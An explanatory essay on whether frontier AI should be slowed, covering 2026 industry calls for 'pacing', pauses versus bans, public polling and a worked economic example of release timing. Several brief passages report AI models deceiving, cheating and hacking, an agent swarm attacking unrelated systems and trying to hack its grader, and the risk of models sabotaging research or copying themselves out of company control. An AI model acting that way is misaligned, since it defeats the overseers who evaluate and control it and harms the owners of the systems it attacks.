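# Should frontier AI be slowed because its effects reach beyond the companies that build it?

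## What is the argument, and what exactly would be slowed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic first used in February 2026. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. During 2026, the heads of some of these companies and more than a thousand of their employees publicly called for ways to slow the work down. Much of their case concerns the effects on people who neither build nor buy the models.

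Deployment means putting a model to use. A company can deploy a model by releasing it to customers or by giving only its own staff access, which Apollo Research (2025), a safety research group, calls internal deployment. For example, by May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's programmers added to the company's software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

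An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If someone steals a model from an AI company and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed by the company's choices about security. Other externalities are beneficial. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of work with outside partners, and each repair protects people who have never heard of the model.

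Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then speeds up the research again. Parts of this already happen. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups. Its staff were still choosing which problems to work on, so this falls short of full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and trains its own successor unaided.

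### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for slowing down has four premises:

1. Frontier AI has large effects on people outside the company that builds it and outside its customers.
2. Companies acting separately will not manage those effects well.
3. Slowing down would buy something useful.
4. What it buys is worth more than what it costs.

Therefore frontier AI should arrive more slowly.

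The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) assert something close to premises 2 and 3. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world may need the option to buy time. They do not commit themselves to premise 4. They ask the US government to help develop the tools for slowing, which a person can want without wanting to slow down.

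Critics of premise 1 usually object that the gravest effects are too remote to plan around. For example, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, called for policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Such evidence appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic reported on Claude agents that ran an open-ended safety research project and designed every experiment themselves. The agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, of which two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Even without this evidence, the objection would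 apply to only part of the premise, since a critic who cares more about nearer harms may well think that those fall on outsiders too.

Someone who doubts premise 2 trusts either the courts or competition to keep companies careful. On the first view, a company that must pay for the harm it does has enough reason to take care, and nobody needs to set its pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation on top of liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage where he says so and endorses it on the ground that the incentives do not line up. Amodei's own experience gives some support to the second view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practice pushes others to match it. Recruits tell the firms they turned down which practice drew them to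 Anthropic, and those firms take an interest in it. The better this works, the weaker premise 2 becomes. Amodei thinks it does work, but he also calls the race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work because its rivals might, "very real", and he asks for legislation in the same essay.

Premise 3 raises the question of what anyone would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) recalls that slowing made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could now use the time to study these behaviors.

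Objections about the downsides of a slowdown challenge premise 4. These downsides include treatments reaching patients later and developers falling behind foreign or less careful rivals. The point about rivals can also count against premise 3, because if a rival reaches the same level of capability on the same date regardless, the world gains no time. If the rival gets there with worse safeguards, the slowdown has done harm, and this possibility worries Anthropic.

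Another complaint is about who is making the argument. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before it raised the idea of a slowdown. That is a reason to check the company's evidence and watch who writes the rules, but all four premises could still be true.

The comparison with electricity shows how someone can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in *Our principles* (2026), expects what people can do with AI to dwarf what they could do with electricity. Electricity also had effects well beyond any one company: power lines started fires and killed people who had never bought any current, and cheap light and motors changed the working day of whole towns. Someone can grant all this, still think the right response was wiring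 codes and inspectors while builders put up power stations as fast as they could, and take the same view of AI. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, draws the opposite lesson from the comparison, that a technology on the scale of electricity calls for a deliberate introduction and that a "mindless race" prevents one. She and a supporter of the first view could agree about the size of the effects but would disagree about whether competition between companies leaves room for inspection, and whether safety rules can wait until after the first accidents.

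### Five things that could go more slowly

People who say "slow down AI" may have any of these in mind:

| What slows | What someone holds back | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Access for the general public | Internal use, research, training of the next model |
| Release in stages | Access for all but a few chosen users | The same, plus those users' work |
| Internal use | The company's own use of its newest model, above all for AI research | Sales to customers; research with older models |
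| Growth of capabilities | Training of stronger models, or the research behind it | Use of the models that already exist |
| Workplace adoption | The speed at which employers hand work to AI | Everything inside the AI companies |

Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model and gave selected partners access first, through Project Glasswing. The company began using the model internally on February 24, 2026, and still had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Governments can also hold back a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage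 Doesn't*.

A limit on internal use is nearly the reverse of a delayed release. The programmer Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison (2026) reposted, argued that the lab with the top-ranked model should let everyone else use it but bar itself from using it for frontier research. The frontier would then stop advancing, and no single lab would gain from having the best tool to itself. Howard was challenging companies that say they want a slowdown; he does not want one himself. Amodei's milder November proposal would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could be used to help build its successors.

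A company can limit the growth of capabilities directly, for example by postponing training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced it was postponing the first stage of training for its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so the two reports differ on whether training or release was slowed.

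Similar-sounding delays can have very different effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled several using AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A six-week training delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects the true figure is a little higher. A 60-to-90-day wait before new models could assist research, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, pushed back the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians of very wide distributions and depend on a contestable model, so the exact numbers are harder to accept than the explanation for the difference. A waiting period stops the newest model from speeding up AI research,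 while AI continues to speed up research during a training delay. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" for another reason, which is that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore lose much of its lead over rivals through a delay that barely changes when dangerous capabilities appear.

Unlike the other things that could be slowed, workplace adoption isn't directly controlled by anything that happens in a laboratory. Anthropic expects major changes in the economy even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. A training delay might therefore do little for someone worried mainly about jobs, and measures aimed at employers might do more. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarizes Amodei's June policy essay, which included two such measures,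 wage insurance and tax credits for retaining workers.

### From release to the growth of capabilities

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the US aviation regulator as a model. Qualified outsiders would test an AI model before its release, and an agency could block it or pull it from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September, Amodei was asking for slower growth in capabilities.

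Inspection before sale suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why testing frontier AI at the point of sale comes too late to prevent some of its dangers. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and employees can misuse it in secret. The model itself may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control, and this could begin during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but someone can still steal the model as long as it exists.

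Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind, both from the summer of 2026. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI's help. Then, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

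Delaying release alone may backfire. AI Futures Project argues in a post that the model a company uses internally to automate research shapes the goals of the more capable model that follows, so checks on the later model may come after the decisive mistake. Delay also leaves the public seeing only older systems, with less chance to notice what is coming and react. The author concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that releasing it lets rivals use it in their own research, which speeds up the whole field. The author is "far from confident" that delays do net harm, and recommends against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down too.

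### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, but not stopping it. There are at least two ways to do this. One is a fixed waiting period, such as 60 or 90 days, after which progress resumes whether or not the safety problems have been solved. Another is to set capability thresholds. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Altman and Greg Brockman, both co-founders of OpenAI, want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next one. A threshold rule has no end date, so it becomes a halt if the safeguards never come.

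A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats it as the simplest and strictest form of pacing. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about pausing AI, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. Anthropic holds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

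People who want to slow frontier AI disagree sharply about whether to pause it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". That is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. A common worry about a pause is that nobody would know when it was safe to end it. A reply to the essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that a company that keeps scaling up has no better way of knowing that it is safe to continue.

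A ban has no planned end, so in practice a long halt counts as a pause only if someone has set terms for lifting it. Some supporters of very long halts care a great deal about those terms. One contributor to the forum discussion *Deconfusing pauses* would welcome a moratorium of years or even decades, but only if it eventually ended. The same contributor was still looking for someone to defend the view that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should never exist.

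## Who has called for slowing down, and how do they put the case?

Campaigners and academics made the early calls to slow frontier AI. Staff at the AI companies joined them in 2026, and the heads of four frontier companies endorsed slower progress on the same Saturday in September. Over time, the demands shifted from an immediate halt to a slower rate of improvement.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

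The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 29, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover existing products or most AI research. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

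Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to work as hard at preventing human extinction from AI as at preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. Signing committed them to little, because the statement contains no request to stop or slow anything. The center wanted to show how many experts took the danger seriously.

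The Future of Life Institute followed up with a tougher demand on October 22, 2025. Its statement, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement set no end date. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field. The unusual mix of other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

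The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. In practice, the two descriptions mean much the same thing until someone can meet the conditions. The organizers wanted companies to leave one kind of system unbuilt rather than slow AI in general, and to keep developing tools for particular problems in fields such as health and energy.

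### The companies' own calls in 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted a way to "slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. Clark told CNN that evening that he was driving a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal", Quartz reported. He was asking for the ability to slow down, rather than for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic would not stop alone because, it argued, this would only change which company was in front. It wanted several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

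The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, along with Amodei and senior safety staff at Google. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes this point and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. The signatories addressed only AI that does AI research and said nothing about slowing the use of AI in offices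 or hospitals.

Some of them went further in their added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

By September the requests were more urgent. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He describes alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards; monitoring means checking that it does. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. His call for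 voluntary slowdowns goes beyond the July statement, which he had also signed, because labs can slow down voluntarily without new tools from the US government.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and left the industry. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. His post drew more than 150 million views in two days. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought his colleagues' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not accuse them of faking it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied that Coxon was right about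 the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then worldwide coordination. Three other AI leaders backed him the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had kept out of the companies' earlier joint appeals, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through "but the direction is correct".

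Nobody in those nine hours named a rate, a date or a model that would be delayed. Anthropic made the only firm commitment, to let the evaluators in, which makes a slowdown easier to check but is not itself a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would expose the whole effort as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

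### How they put the case

People who want a slowdown often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Gao likened the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, and Clark pointed to arms control as proof that bitter rivals can agree on limits. The comparison mainly supports premise 1, since a nuclear war would kill people who had no part in starting it. Arms control adds some support for the idea that a slowdown is possible, though Anthropic concedes that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that treaty inspections took decades to develop. Unlike a warhead, AI also has customers who benefit from it. It finds software flaws and may help find cures, and the comparison doesn't help us decide whether a delay is worth losing those benefits, which is what premise 4 is about.

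People who want to go faster can also draw on the history of the bomb. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed that fear in September, when he said that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

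Pandemics and aviation are weaker comparisons for arguing that AI should be slowed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used pandemics to argue for preparing early, observing in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". A virus spreads to strangers, which again fits premise 1, but nobody earns money by spreading one, so the comparison doesn't support premise 2, that competing companies will manage the effects badly. Aviation, which Amodei used as a model in June, fits premise 2 better, since airlines and manufacturers compete and still answer to a regulator. But it supports inspection rather than a slowdown, because an aviation authority certifies aircraft one design at a time and doesn't limit how fast engineers may improve the next one.

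The most direct support for premise 2 is the claim that no company can leave the race on its own. The 2023 letter described "an out-of-control race", and according to Gao, "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This explains how a company can sincerely want a slowdown and still not slow down, but companies can also use it as an excuse to do nothing in the meantime. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly speeding up such research is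 the right thing for the field to do collectively.

The race framing is also slightly too simple, because companies sometimes stop by themselves. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Pachocki promises that the company will withhold further scaling on its own "as needed". So companies in the race have some room for caution, but people who use this framing seldom say how much.

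The July statement's phrase "the option to buy time" is the mildest form of premise 3, which may be why so many people with different views could sign. The phrase leaves out what would be given up for the time, how much of it anyone needs and what they would do with it. Amodei is more specific and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The best argument on the other side, according to Pachocki, is that the world needs much smarter models soon to defend itself against dangerous AI built by others. On that view, some of the delay would hurt the defenders, although he adds that this argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

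Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is about consent. People who gamble only their own money need nobody's permission, but here the companies are accused of risking other people's lives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had made the same complaint a year earlier, saying that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Of all the framings, this is closest to the claim that society should have a say in the pace. It supports premise 1 but leaves out both the probability of harm and the possible benefits. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, with no record of similar cases to check it against. Someone with an incurable illness may want development to go quickly in the hope of a cure. The gambling comparison also suggests that people would be safe if one company stopped, which may not be true if the others continue.

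Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post by Coxon, an insider, who wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and added that many executives sound sensible to the press and express fear in private. His testimony adds no new argument for slowing down, but it makes premises 1 and 2 more believable because he described the competition from inside two of the competing companies. He also gained nothing obvious by speaking. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested. That answers the charge of self-interest against him, but not against executives who still hold their shares.

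People who work in a lab have good evidence about what models do there and how much pressure the staff are under, but no special knowledge of China's plans or of how much a delay would harm patients, and premises 3 and 4 depend mostly on those questions. The people who sign statements are also self-selected, and employees who disagree have published no list of their own. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". This is a fair criticism of Coxon's post, which gave a warning but didn't propose a plan.

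### From "pause" to "pacing"

In June Anthropic used both "slow" and "temporarily pause". News headlines kept only "pause", including one in Fortune that described the company as urging "a global pause on development". The July statement avoided the word "pause". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and he told reporters that week that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials. By September Amodei was saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress "will still seem fast".

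There are good reasons for the change in wording besides public relations. A pause is all or nothing, while a company or government can slow down by almost any amount. That matters to Amodei because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. "Pause" had also become easy to attack in Washington. "We can't pause," Bessent said four days before Amodei's essay, "because the Chinese won't pause." A company with investors can also agree to a slowdown, because it allows training to continue. Axios describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with about 40 percent of the US stock market tied to it.

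The same flexibility makes "pacing" too weak a word for people who want a ban. The October 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who could not build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Pacing would let them continue toward it as long as they take "adequate time" and outside evaluators confirm this, but the statement's signatories object to the goal itself. The actor Stephen Fry, one of them, called superintelligence "a frontier too far". If the signatories are right that nobody knows how to control such a system, building it two years later would only postpone the disaster, unless someone learns how to control it in the meantime.

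They also disagree about the public's role. The October signatories made public consent a condition for going ahead, whereas Amodei treats public deliberation as one benefit of extra time. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders takes the stricter side and is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Supporters of pacing can reply that a worldwide ban needs an agreement with China that does not exist, while a single company can let evaluators in right away. That is some reason to begin with evaluators, but it does not address the worry that companies might take this first step and never take the others.

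### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast. The best recent evidence is a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, conducted on September 24–28, 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and that only 8 percent said AI was moving too slowly. In a January Fox News poll, 59 percent said "too quickly," according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports a figure of 71 percent from a YouGov poll for the Economist. The polls differ in their dates, samples and questions, so the gaps between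 their results may not mean much.

People can think AI is developing "too fast" for several reasons without caring whether a lab postpones its next training run. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) talked to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main concern is losing his job, and he imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Other people worry about data centers. In one poll described by RealClearPolling, 29 percent named higher electricity bills as their biggest concern, compared with 21 percent who named job losses.

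Support stays high when pollsters propose a pause, but the questions make it easy to agree. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. The question began by saying that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". It did not mention any experts who opposed the pause. Sixty-seven percent were in favor, 16 percent were against and 17 percent were unsure. Someone who mostly wants stronger regulations could easily say yes. In the Future of Life Institute's poll the same year, 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That is a much heavier demand, because the pause would never end if nobody could prove safety. The similar results despite such different demands suggest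 that many people were responding to the general idea rather than the specific terms.

The institute also found 73 percent in favor of "slow, heavily regulated" development, but the phrase combines two policies, so someone who wants strict rules and fast progress has no good way to answer. Only 5 percent wanted development to go "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted that 5 percent from 100, which counts the roughly one fifth of respondents who chose neither answer as opponents of a race.

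When people are offered milder options, fewer choose the strict ones. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, offered competing approaches and varied the wording to see whether preferences held. A majority preferred measures to make AI's deployment safe over either an outright ban or no rules. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that when voters consider superintelligence by itself, more than half oppose companies building it. Both answers are consistent with wanting most AI to continue under rules and superintelligence not to be built.

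Poll wording matters most when the question mentions China. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. The only drawback that question mentioned was slower development, which many respondents would not consider a drawback. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that in a Fox News poll that December, 8 in 10 voters still favored a careful approach, against 2 in 10 for rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, few people will say that they oppose being careful. In April 2026, Change Research made voters choose more directly, between stricter rules and America's lead, and a majority chose the rules, according to *Voters Prioritize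 AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

RAND, a policy research organization, asked respondents to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, but not what they would give up for it. Most considered it crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Campaigners for and against a slowdown can therefore each find a poll to quote. The results are compatible, since people can want both to lead and to have rules, but the question that forces a choice between the two is a better guide to what they would give up. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said it was highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control.

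Asking several questions and averaging the answers can reduce the effect of wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. One supported public campaigns to slow AI, one supported government regulation to slow it, and one opposed such regulation and was scored in reverse. The reversed item helps correct for people who agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. But averaging also makes someone who likes the campaigns and distrusts the government look undecided.

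Agreement also doesn't mean that people care much about the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favors AI regulation. Half said that AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The first result alone would therefore overstate how many votes a politician could win by supporting a slowdown.

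Polls can be good evidence of whether people consent to the present pace. They cannot show that a slowdown would work, because respondents have no special knowledge of whether researchers would use the time well or whether Chinese labs would catch up. The questions also leave out most of the possible drawbacks of a slowdown. Pollsters did not ask, for example, how many months respondents would wait for a new medicine. All these polls are American, although frontier AI affects people well beyond the United States. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement, wrote that as a foreign national he saw an American-backed effort as "existential" for everyone's prosperity and the liberties of the free world.

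## Why might a company release AI sooner than is good for everyone else?

A company that has trained a new model can release it now or spend longer testing it. As a business decision, this means weighing the extra profit from an early release against the damages the company may have to pay if something goes wrong. Other people's gains and losses count only to the extent that customers pay for the gains or courts make the company pay for the losses. A company run by conscientious people can therefore release a model sooner than is good for everyone else. Under other conditions, the company would release it too late for the same reason.

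### A release decision in numbers

In an invented example, a developer would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model now rather than in a year. Releasing it now carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $2,000 billion of harm to outsiders, and a year of further testing would halve that chance. Economists compare such risks by their expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. The expected harm is $40 billion for a release now and $20 billion for a release in a year, so waiting avoids $20 billion of expected harm.

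The developer has much less to gain from waiting than society does, because it can pay at most $500 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected liability is 2 percent of that, or $10 billion, if it releases now, and 1 percent, or $5 billion, if it waits. Waiting would save it $5 billion in expected liability but lose it $10 billion in profit, so it releases now. If that profit were the only benefit of an early release, society would be better off waiting.

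But users benefit from an early release too. Suppose that an extra year with the model is worth $15 billion more to them than they pay for it. Added to the developer's $10 billion profit, that makes an early release worth $25 billion, which is more than the $20 billion of expected harm that waiting would avoid, so releasing early is also better for society. Now suppose that $8 billion of the developer's profit comes from customers who would otherwise have bought much the same service from a rival. The rival loses what the developer gains, so that money isn't a benefit to society. The total benefit falls to $17 billion, which is less than the expected harm, so waiting is better for society.

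| Whose decision | Gain from releasing now | Saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $10 billion | $5 billion | Release |
| Society, if profit is the only benefit | $10 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| Society, with the benefit to users | $25 billion | $20 billion | Release |
| Society, if $8 billion of the profit is taken from rivals | $17 billion | $20 billion | Wait |

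The developer's own figures are the same throughout, so we can't infer from its decision to release whether the release is good for other people. Effects on outsiders aren't by themselves a reason to delay, because some of them are good. A company leans toward releasing too early when it keeps a larger share of the benefits than the share of the harm it pays for. With $25 billion of benefits, for example, the developer keeps 40 percent of them and would pay for 25 percent of the harm.

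The answer also depends on how much safer the model becomes during the wait. If a year of testing cut the chance of disaster only from 2 to 1.5 percent, it would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, and an early release would be better for society in both versions that count users. Nobody can measure these probabilities well for a real model, and small changes in them can reverse the decision.

### Benefits the company doesn't keep

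Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American businesses captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

If frontier AI follows that pattern, companies may be too cautious. For example, an early release might create $180 billion of value, of which the developer would keep $4 billion, roughly Nordhaus's share. If the risks were the same as before, the developer would wait, because releasing early would add $5 billion in expected liability, more than it would earn. Society would give up $180 billion of value to avoid $20 billion of expected harm. The fact that AI affects outsiders therefore doesn't by itself show that it should arrive more slowly.

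However, Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, and it measures their total value rather than the value of having them a year sooner. If a company releases a model three months before a rival releases a comparable one, users gain only three months of better service, but the company may win customers who stay for years. The company's gain could then be a large part of the social gain, or even exceed it. The estimate also covers only benefits, so it doesn't show how much of the harm from a disaster the company would bear.

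### Learning about the danger before everyone depends on it

The example treats the chance of disaster as known, but people often find out how dangerous a technology is only after it has spread. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) used a mathematical model to study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology under those conditions. Each sector in the model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date and damages every sector that has adopted the technology and cannot switch back, in proportion to how capable the technology has become by then. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

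Going slowly helps because time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If every sector had adopted the technology on the first day, this evidence would come too late for those that could not switch back.

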